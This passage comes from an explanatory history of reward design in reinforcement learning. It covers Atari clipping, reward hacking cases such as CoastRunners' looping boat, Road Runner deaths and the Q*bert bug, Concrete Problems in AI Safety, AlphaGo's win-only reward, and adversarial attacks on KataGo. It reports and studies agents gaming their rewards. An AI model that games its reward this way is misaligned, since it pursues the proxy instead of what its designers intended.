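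*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats both clipping and discounting as handcrafted objectives that make learning simpler but differ from the one used to judge the agent. The game's score was already a proxy for playing well, and clipping replaced it with a further proxy. Clipping worked better than the Bowling example would suggest. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

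### Putting the real score back

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, removed clipping and dealt with the differences in scale inside the learning algorithm. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values that the network is learning to predict. It trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the raw target $Y$, so the numbers have a similar size in every game. To recover a prediction in real points, it multiplies the network's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$.

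A large new reward changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and that alone would alter every prediction the network makes, including those that were already right. Pop-Art cancels this by adjusting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in the network's last layer at the same moment:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

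Pop-Art's rescaling leaves predictions in real points unchanged and alters only the scale of future corrections. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of a correction varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With Pop-Art, it varied by a factor of less than a hundred for 95% of games.

Changing the reward visibly changed how the agent played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the unclipped agent, which used Pop-Art, hunted ghosts and scored more. Scores also rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher but fell in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. Across 57 games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 and worse in 25. Its median advantage was 0.4 percentage points and its mean advantage was 34, so a few large gains account for most of the improvement.

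Training on the real score could lower it, as happened in Time Pilot. The agent with Pop-Art learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer play earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99. The agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so a reward 12 seconds away keeps only about 16% of its value. Clipping had partly hidden this problem by making the mothership unattractive.

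Researchers continued to use both approaches for some years. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of the human score with clipping and 101% without. By 2021, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, the leading agents instead compressed their value estimates with a function that shrinks large numbers more than small ones. A ghost still affects the network's updates more than a pellet does, but no longer dozens of times more.

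### Montezuma's Revenge and the missing reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player controls an explorer in an underground pyramid. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key. The player loses a life by mistiming a jump. Like the car, an agent in this game needs many correct moves in a row before its first reward, and it almost never makes them by pressing buttons at random.

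In DeepMind's larger test of DQN, published in *Nature* in 2015, the agent scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play, while the human tester scored over 4,000. Reward clipping didn't cause the failure, since there were no rewards to clip. People do better because they bring knowledge that the score doesn't supply. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a human player expects climbing a ladder to be useful and touching a skull to be harmful before either affects the score.

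Some early remedies supplied part of that knowledge. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started some training games from positions that human players had reached, some of which were close to a reward. They reported substantial improvements over earlier methods. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) split the agent into one part that chose an intermediate goal, defined by objects and their relations, and another that learned to reach it. This is close to a shaping reward for subgoals, although the agent decides which subgoal to attempt. Other researchers rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations.

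Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber announced in 2018, got much further by changing how the agent searched. It kept an archive of situations it had reached, restored one of them from the emulator's memory, explored from there with random actions, and added anything new to the archive. Restoring a situation meant the agent didn't have to replay a long and dangerous route correctly just to try one new move at the end. A second stage trained a network to repeat the best routes under small random disturbances.

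Whether this solved the game depended on the rules of the test. Toromanoff and colleagues objected that Go-Explore removed randomness during training. They required the same conditions in training and testing because that is closer to realistic tasks. The Go-Explore team argued for both benchmarks that require this and benchmarks that don't. DeepMind's Agent57 settled the question in 2020 by passing the usual human baseline in all 57 games, including this one, with the help of a novelty bonus and without restoring saved positions.

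### CoastRunners

Rewards were plentiful in CoastRunners, the boat-racing game. It was a browser game in Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents, though some accounts call it an Atari game. The first-hand account is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei.

Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

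The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, this was more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way, so better training on the same reward would not have sent the boat to the finish line.

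In OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, the game's own score was the whole reward, so nobody had added the targets to a correct reward. DeepMind's 2020 retelling instead describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, which would make CoastRunners a second case of the circling bicycle. A bad shaping reward can be removed and the original reward kept, but without the targets the CoastRunners agent would have little or nothing to learn from until somebody wrote a reward for finishing.

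OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's play, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It noted that with the last approach, an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries only a small penalty might treat it as unimportant where it is dangerous. The post tests none of these remedies. It describes a single game, so it shows that rewarding the score can fail, but not how often.

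### Losing lives for points

Other agents learned to raise their scores by dying. In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed and runs from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that researchers had already seen in 2016. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes it repeat part of that level. It scores more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

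Saunders and colleagues tried to stop this. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to cost it a life on Level 1. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over. The usual exploit disappeared, but after 16 million frames the agent found another version, in which it ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The blocking network let this through, presumably because it had seen nothing similar. Correcting mistakes in the training examples reduced deaths to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without blocking.

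Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two exploits in Q\*bert, a game in which a small creature hops between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which needs no Q-values. In each round, the strategy makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, and combines the 50 that scored highest. They did not clip the scores.

In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to win back the life the agent had lost.

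The other solution used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the next round, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different openings. The best of their three main runs averaged 263,242 points, about what eight scores near a million would produce, so hardly any of its games scored close to that average. The other two runs averaged roughly 16,700 and 5,100.

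These cases differ in whether the agent's strategy earned more points than ordinary good play. It did in the lagoon and with the Q\*bert bug, so the fault there lay in the score or the program. The Road Runner agent would eventually have scored more by mastering Level 2, so it failed to maximise even its reward. Toromanoff and colleagues report the same failure in Bank Heist, where an agent spent all of training collecting one bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and never reached a good score. Better exploration could help in Road Runner and Bank Heist, but in CoastRunners it would only make the agent more likely to find the lagoon.

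The training set-up can also discourage deliberate death. DQN and several later agents treated the loss of the first life as the end of a training game. No points can follow a death under that rule, so an agent gains nothing by dying. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training games continue through all the lives so that the agent could learn strategies that span several of them.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

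Six months before the CoastRunners post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had argued that researchers should study such failures as a class. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and divides them into five research problems. One is reward hacking. The main example is an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.

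Amodei and colleagues argue that bad rewards have general causes and are not just individual mistakes to be fixed case by case. An agent may see only part of what it is supposed to change, as the robot does. A complicated system has more bugs for an agent to find. A measure chosen because it usually goes along with success may stop doing so once an agent optimizes it, which is Goodhart's law. A reward that relies on a learned concept inherits the errors of the network that learned it. Some objectives amplify themselves, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular. Finally, every reward is computed somewhere in the physical world, and a capable enough agent could interfere with the computation.

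The game cases fit parts of this list well. CoastRunners is an example of Goodhart's law, and the Q\*bert bug is an example of a flaw in a complicated system. None of the agents here tampered with the program that computed its reward, so these games provide no evidence about that last cause.

Amodei and colleagues also list possible defences, including combining several rewards, planting loopholes as tripwires, and capping the reward. They warn that a cap may have to apply to the total instead of to each step. The Atari results support this warning, because clipping caps the reward at each step, which stops an agent from chasing one very large reward but not from collecting a small one indefinitely.

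The paper predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Ten years later, Dharna and colleagues call surprising behaviour of this kind commonplace in modern AI. But they chose their accounts for being surprising, so the collection shows that the problem has persisted but can't show whether it has become more common.

### "Superhuman on Atari"

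Claims that agents play Atari at a superhuman level depend on which human they are compared with. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and said they were not offering an accurate human benchmark. For the 2015 version of DQN, DeepMind used a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula that became standard:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

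The formula gives random play 0% and the tester 100%. Toromanoff and colleagues applied it to the world records for 58 games. The median record was about 4,400%, so in a typical game the record holder scored about 44 times as far above random play as the tester did.

The best agent tested, which combined two strong descendants of DQN, had a median score of 3.1% on a scale where the record for each game was 100%. It beat the record in 4 of the 58 games, but most of its results were below 10%. It had trained on 200 million frames of each game, equal to more than five weeks of continuous play. These figures come from one training run per game, although repeated runs on 14 games gave similar results.

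The comparison also depends on the rules of play. Many record scores took people several hours to reach, while researchers commonly stopped agents after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score mostly measures how long it was allowed to play. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at a million points and the emulator reports this as a loss of a million, so a nearly perfect player can end with almost any score.

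Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had already shown how widely evaluation methods differed. They recommended, among other things, occasionally repeating the agent's previous action at random, because the emulator is otherwise deterministic and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained the Rainbow agent under these recommendations, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the record, a drop nearly as large as Rainbow's advantage over DQN.

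In 2020 Agent57 outscored the professional tester in every game in the standard set, so that comparison could no longer show progress. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes Agent57's success to a controller that adapts learning to each game by choosing how much the agent explores and how heavily it discounts future rewards. Poor choices of these two settings had held agents back in Kangaroo, where they never left the first level, and in Time Pilot. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still judged agents far from superhuman, because they fell short of many human world records and needed vastly more play than people do. In 2023 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported agents that had passed 24 of those records, a large minority of the set, after a billion frames of training.

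## 2016–2026: Go and chess, where winning is the whole reward

The rules of Go and chess define who has won, and a program can check the result after every game, so training doesn't need a proxy for good play, such as an Atari score. DeepMind made the result the only reward for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which beat the strongest human players and the strongest earlier programs between 2015 and 2017. Researchers later found that a program of the same design, far stronger than any person, would lose nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs could beat, even though nothing was wrong with the program's reward.

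In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 intersections. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, usually gets 7.5 extra points, called komi, and the half point prevents ties.

### One number at the end

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) defines AlphaGo's reward as zero at every step until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Territory, captured stones and elegant play earn nothing unless they help to win. AlphaGo Zero's reward is the same. AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017)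 adds a reward of 0 for a draw. AlphaZero therefore maximises its expected result, whereas AlphaGo Zero maximised its probability of winning.

Chess programmers had traditionally given their programs much more guidance. Stockfish, the champion program that AlphaZero played, judged positions by hand-written features such as the value of each piece, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. According to *Learning to Play*, Go is so subtle that researchers never found successful rules of thumb for it, and programs had to get their knowledge from records of human games or from playing themselves. The bare reward was therefore partly a necessity in Go, since designers can't write a useful potential if they can't tell good positions from bad ones.

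A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a single reward at the end is very sparse.

### How self-play and search make it learnable

A learner needs variation in its results to tell better games from worse ones. A beginner who plays only experts loses every game and learns nothing, like the car that never reaches the finish line. A beginner who plays a copy of itself wins about half the time. If the chance of winning is $p$, the variance of a ±1 result is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even match and about 0.004 for a player who wins one game in a thousand.

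The copy also improves whenever the learner does, so games stay close to even while the standard of play rises. This gives the learner a curriculum that nobody has to design, as self-play did for TD-Gammon in backgammon.

Self-play still produces only one result for a whole game. If the loser played seventy good moves and one terrible one, they all receive the same −1. AlphaGo Zero learns more from each game by looking ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network with two outputs for each position: a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the result, $v$. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates 1,600 continuations. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average $v$ of the positions already examined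 beyond that move, and the second is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher probability in $\mathbf{p}$ and shrinks as the search returns to them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program updates the averages along the path.

The search ends with a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it tried each move. These are usually much better than the network's first guesses, so training uses them as a target. With $z$ as the final result, the program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

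$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss trains the network to predict the winner. The second trains it to choose immediately the moves it previously needed search to find, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the process repeats.

The reward is as sparse as before, but every position now also has a training target that indicates which moves to prefer. The search produces these targets by ranking moves by the predicted result of the game, so they add no second goal and are not shaping rewards. However, a serious error in the predictions can carry over into the targets.

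The original AlphaGo's first network learned to imitate people using 30 million positions from online games, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of that network then played for the ±1 reward against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. This copy beat the imitator in more than 80% of games, but the imitator guided the search better, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaZero dropped the human games and the earlier opponents, and always trained on games played by its latest network.

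### Results and Move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, becoming the first program to defeat a professional at full-sized Go. In March 2016 it won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, according to New Atlas. The table gives the results of those matches and of later matches between programs.

| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
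| AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days' training | The version that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days' training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days' training | 60–40 |

AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. During games, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

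The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves instead of learning from self-play. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, and at first it also played better. Within 24 hours, the self-taught network was beating it. Agreement with experts was a good proxy for strength up to a point, but rewarding wins continued to improve play beyond that point.

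The self-taught program learned Go in a different order from people. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner, although captures earned no reward. Later it learned to build territory and keep groups alive. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the board, are among the first things a person learns, but the program learned them only much later.

Move 37 is the best-known example of what a reward for winning can produce. AlphaGo played it in the second game against Lee. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers recommend that move only on the third or fourth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver, who led the research, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, watching with colleagues in London, remembers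 spending an hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. AlphaGo won the game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* quotes a professional who saw "great beauty" in its opening.

A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the search starts from the imitation network's human-like preferences but can override them when it finds moves that lead to better results, which is how moves like Move 37 arise. A reward bonus for conventional play would have counted against that move.

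Rewarding AlphaGo for territory could also have made it play worse. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which it placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which, according to a Go proverb, leads to defeat. The stones secured only four points, but they kept White's stones apart, and AlphaGo gradually turned that into a winning position. An agent rewarded for territory during the game might never have learned that this exchange was worthwhile.

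Dharna and colleagues attribute such discoveries and reward hacking to the same process. Training keeps whatever behavior earns reward, including behavior no designer thought of. Because Go agents are rewarded only for winning, an unexpected strategy that earns reward also wins the game.

### Winning by half a point

In May 2017 AlphaGo won the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, explained afterwards that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and ignores the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

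Suppose AlphaGo has to choose between two moves near the end of a game. Each loses by 5 points if it doesn't win.

| | Chance of winning | Margin when it wins | Expected reward | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.99 | 0.5 points | 0.98 | 0.4 points |
| Move B | 0.95 | 20 points | 0.90 | 18.8 points |

The reward favours move A, and would even if move B won by 200 points. Move A looks weak to a person who expects a strong player to take every available point.

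During the match with Lee, observers had wondered whether AlphaGo was giving up points for safety. A professional commentator described its 80th move in the first game as "slack". SmartGo's *Four More Games* raises the possibility that the program had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the remaining ways to lose. That is a guess about one move, and there are no final scores to check it against because, according to VentureBeat, every game of the match ended in resignation. The reward is better evidence, since giving up points for safety is correct when only winning counts.

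AlphaGo also gets the same reward whether it loses by 30 points or by half a point. When it fell behind in the fourth game, which it lost, it began to make threats that Lee could easily answer. Kierulf (2016) points out in *Wishful Thinking* that such moves lose points or waste later opportunities. But if AlphaGo estimates that every sensible move has almost no chance of winning, a threat that works only when the opponent overlooks it can rank highest.

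"Safe" here means only safe from losing. In poker, where the stakes are money, pursuing expected reward in the same way can look reckless. Dharna and colleagues describe how Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 to win a pot of one or two hundred dollars.

Go players raised a more practical objection. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Bill Spight worried that a program that gives away points while ahead may later make a mistake bigger than its remaining lead. Another player replied that the estimated chance of winning already includes that risk. Spight answered that the estimate also has errors.

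If the estimate has missed a 5% chance of a later three-point mistake, move A's real chance of winning is about 0.94, because the mistake would turn its half-point wins into losses. Move B leads by 20 points, so it would still win after the mistake, and its chance stays at 0.95. Move B is now the better choice for a player who cares only about winning. Another contributor to the same thread proposed letting AlphaGo maximise points whenever two moves had nearly equal chances of winning, partly as a buffer against blind spots.

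### Adding the score to the goal

David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, built something close to this into KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, has the search maximise

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final score difference and $b$ is the width of the board, usually 19. The first term is the familiar +1 or −1. The second rewards a better score, with a weight $c$ of 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, the program sets $x_0$ to the score it currently expects. The curve is steepest there and flattens out on both sides, so a few likely points count for more than a small chance of a huge gain.

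If KataGo's expected final lead is 10 points, the formula with $c=0.4$ gives move A a value of 0.86 and move B a value of 1.01. KataGo would choose B, lowering its chance of winning by four percentage points. Any $c$ above about 0.14 reverses AlphaGo's choice in this example, so the score term does more than break ties.

KataGo's score term remains in the final total and changes which policies are best. Potential-based shaping could not do this. The shaping theorem requires the potential to return to zero when the game ends, so a narrow win and a large one finish with the same return. Wu could have used the expected lead as a potential of this kind.

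Wu also used the score without changing the agent's goal. KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point, as well as who will win. When a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points shows where the error was, which the result alone can't do. These predictions noticeably sped up learning. They give the network the extra information that designers often want from a shaping reward, without adding to the agent's reward.

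Wu deliberately changed KataGo's goal by adding the score term, to make the program more useful for people who analyse their games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with free stones. Winning is an incomplete proxy for what someone reviewing a game wants, because even in a won game they still want to know which move lost ten points.

Chess has no margin of victory, but its wins differ in length, and a win in 10 moves earns the same +1 as a win in 100. A program with a winning position may therefore shuffle its pieces without finishing the game. Samuel's small penalty for delay dealt with the same problem in checkers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, addresses it with a network output that predicts how many moves remain and a small preference in the search for shorter wins.

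Whether these additions change the goal depends on whether the program can calculate every game to the end. In KataGo's formula, every win is worth at least 0.6 and every loss at most −0.6, so a program that could do this would never give up a win for points. It would use the score only to choose between winning moves. Likewise, a small enough preference for short wins would affect only its choice between winning moves. Real programs have to choose between moves whose results are uncertain, so they can give up some chance of winning for more points or a faster win.

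### Two attacks on KataGo

By 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it could compete with top professionals even without search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs purely to beat it. They used much the same method as AlphaZero, but each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query that network about any position but didn't use its internal parameters. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, they started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

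The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The attacker secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would ordinarily agree that those stones were doomed and remove them. But KataGo was playing under Tromp–Taylor rules, which are designed for computers and count every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo passed without capturing the stray stones, and the attacker passed too. The attacker got points for its corner, and neither player got points for the area with stray stones in it.

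This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Critics fairly object that KataGo had won those games by the standards of human Go, and that the attacker exploited a technicality. KataGo did lose under the rules it was set to play by, but the losses reveal little about its skill at Go.

Wang and colleagues then removed the technicality by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against this patched version. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo could save the ring but fails to defend it in time. For most of such a game, KataGo predicts that it will win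 with over 99% confidence, and the prediction often collapses just one move before the capture.

The table shows how often the ring attack, which researchers call the cyclic attack, succeeded as KataGo searched more positions per move.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 96% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
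| Original | 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but it isn't a practical fix, because searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The attacker captures KataGo's stones by the ordinary rule, so the points are lost under any scoring system and the objection about scoring doesn't apply. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free stones. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other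 leading Go programs.

The computer attacker plays poorly and loses to amateurs, so professionals would beat it easily. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the three cannot be ranked in a single order of strength.

### Why an exact reward left the weakness in place

The reward function scores these games correctly, giving KataGo −1 each time it loses its ring. The reward is therefore not at fault by the test that separates reward hacking from other failures. KataGo still plays to win but misjudges the position, so this also does not look like the goal misgeneralisation seen in the video game CoinRun, where agents skilfully headed for the wrong place.

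The problem was the choice of training games. Training maximised KataGo's reward for beating copies of itself, but its makers wanted a program that could beat anyone. The opponent is part of the environment, so the reward could be exact and the training objective still be a proxy.

In self-play, both players are copies of the same network, so they make the same mistakes. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, the copy that owns the ring won't defend it and the other won't attack it. The ring survives, which appears to confirm the evaluation. The −1 reward for losing can correct this error only after an opponent that doesn't share it captures a ring.

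Wu took unusual care to vary KataGo's games. He randomised the board size, the komi and some of the rules, and started 5% of games with odd openings. But random variation is very unlikely to produce a large ring of stones that is then surrounded in the right way, because that takes an opponent with a plan.

In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game like Go no opponent can exploit a player at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues' results show that a real program can remain far from that ideal even after becoming superhuman. In separate work, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy of AlphaZero for Go and won 65% of games when it searched 800 positions per move.

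AlphaGo's one loss to Lee was a much earlier hint of this. Hassabis said the loss exposed a "gap in the knowledge" of the program, New Atlas reports. AlphaGo's makers could study the gap because a strong opponent had found it.

### Training against the attack

If KataGo's weakness came from a lack of experience with ring attacks, training on them should fix it. KataGo's developers tried this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. It worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The attacker learned a slightly different form of the attack and won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

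Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more than twice as much of this training. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, using 18% of its games, and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

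| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's own, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

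In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives the attacker two stones as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack depends on this rule, but KataGo had trained with it, and its network received the forbidden moves as part of its input. The gift would have been pointless even without the rule.

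The nine rounds gave KataGo some protection. The new attacker, which started from an early version of the original attacker and never played the versions of KataGo from the earlier rounds, did well at 512 positions of search but almost never won at 4,096. The original KataGo lacked this resistance. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at a very high level of search, after using about a quarter as much computing as the defender. The attack in every round was some form of ring, and the rings varied in size, place and contents in ways that a person would find no harder to handle.

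Tests on a vision transformer largely rule out convolutional networks as the cause. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players, but even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move. That share is small, but amateurs beat the attacker. A separate group found that a hybrid of the two network types was more robust than a convolutional one but still vulnerable to some rings.

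Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives a program little reason to explore. They don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. Their results suggest that both play a part. Self-play explains why KataGo had hardly ever encountered a ring attack before 2022, but the defended versions had encountered many and still failed on the next variation. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation and apply it to rings of any shape.

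Training on enough attacks may leave no useful variation for an attacker to find. Defending against any one attack takes little computing, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or replacing the single self-play opponent with a varied population. They also propose letting a program keep learning while under attack. KataGo's network stayed fixed during these matches, so an attacker that found a winning method could use it again in the next game.

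## 2016–2024: rewards from novelty, human judgement and learned models

The rules of Go determine who wins, so DeepMind could use the result as the reward. In other tasks, the agent almost never reaches a reward, or there is no rule for judging success. From 2016, researchers tried replacing or supplementing hand-written rewards with measures of how unfamiliar a situation is, people's comparisons of short video clips, and the outputs of other neural networks, but agents exploited all three.

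### Counting visits and measuring surprise

A novelty bonus is a reward the agent earns for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. The simplest version counts visits. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, it receives

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. The bonus that sent the bicycle in circles paid the same amount on every lap, but this one shrinks with repetition, so a loop gradually stops being worthwhile.

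An Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, which makes nearly every count zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be its estimate for a screen just before the agent sees it, and $\rho'$ its estimate for the same screen just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$, with $n$ the total number of screens. Solving for $N$ gives a "pseudo-count":

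$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises its estimated probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1, whereas a rise from 1% to only 1.01% gives a pseudo-count of about 99. A screen that resembles familiar ones also gets a higher count, even if the agent has never seen that exact screen.

The team tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which DQN had scored zero. Within 50 million frames their agent was consistently getting through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points.

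Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty by prediction error instead. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The second trains on the screens the agent visits, learning to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the second network's error,

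$$\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

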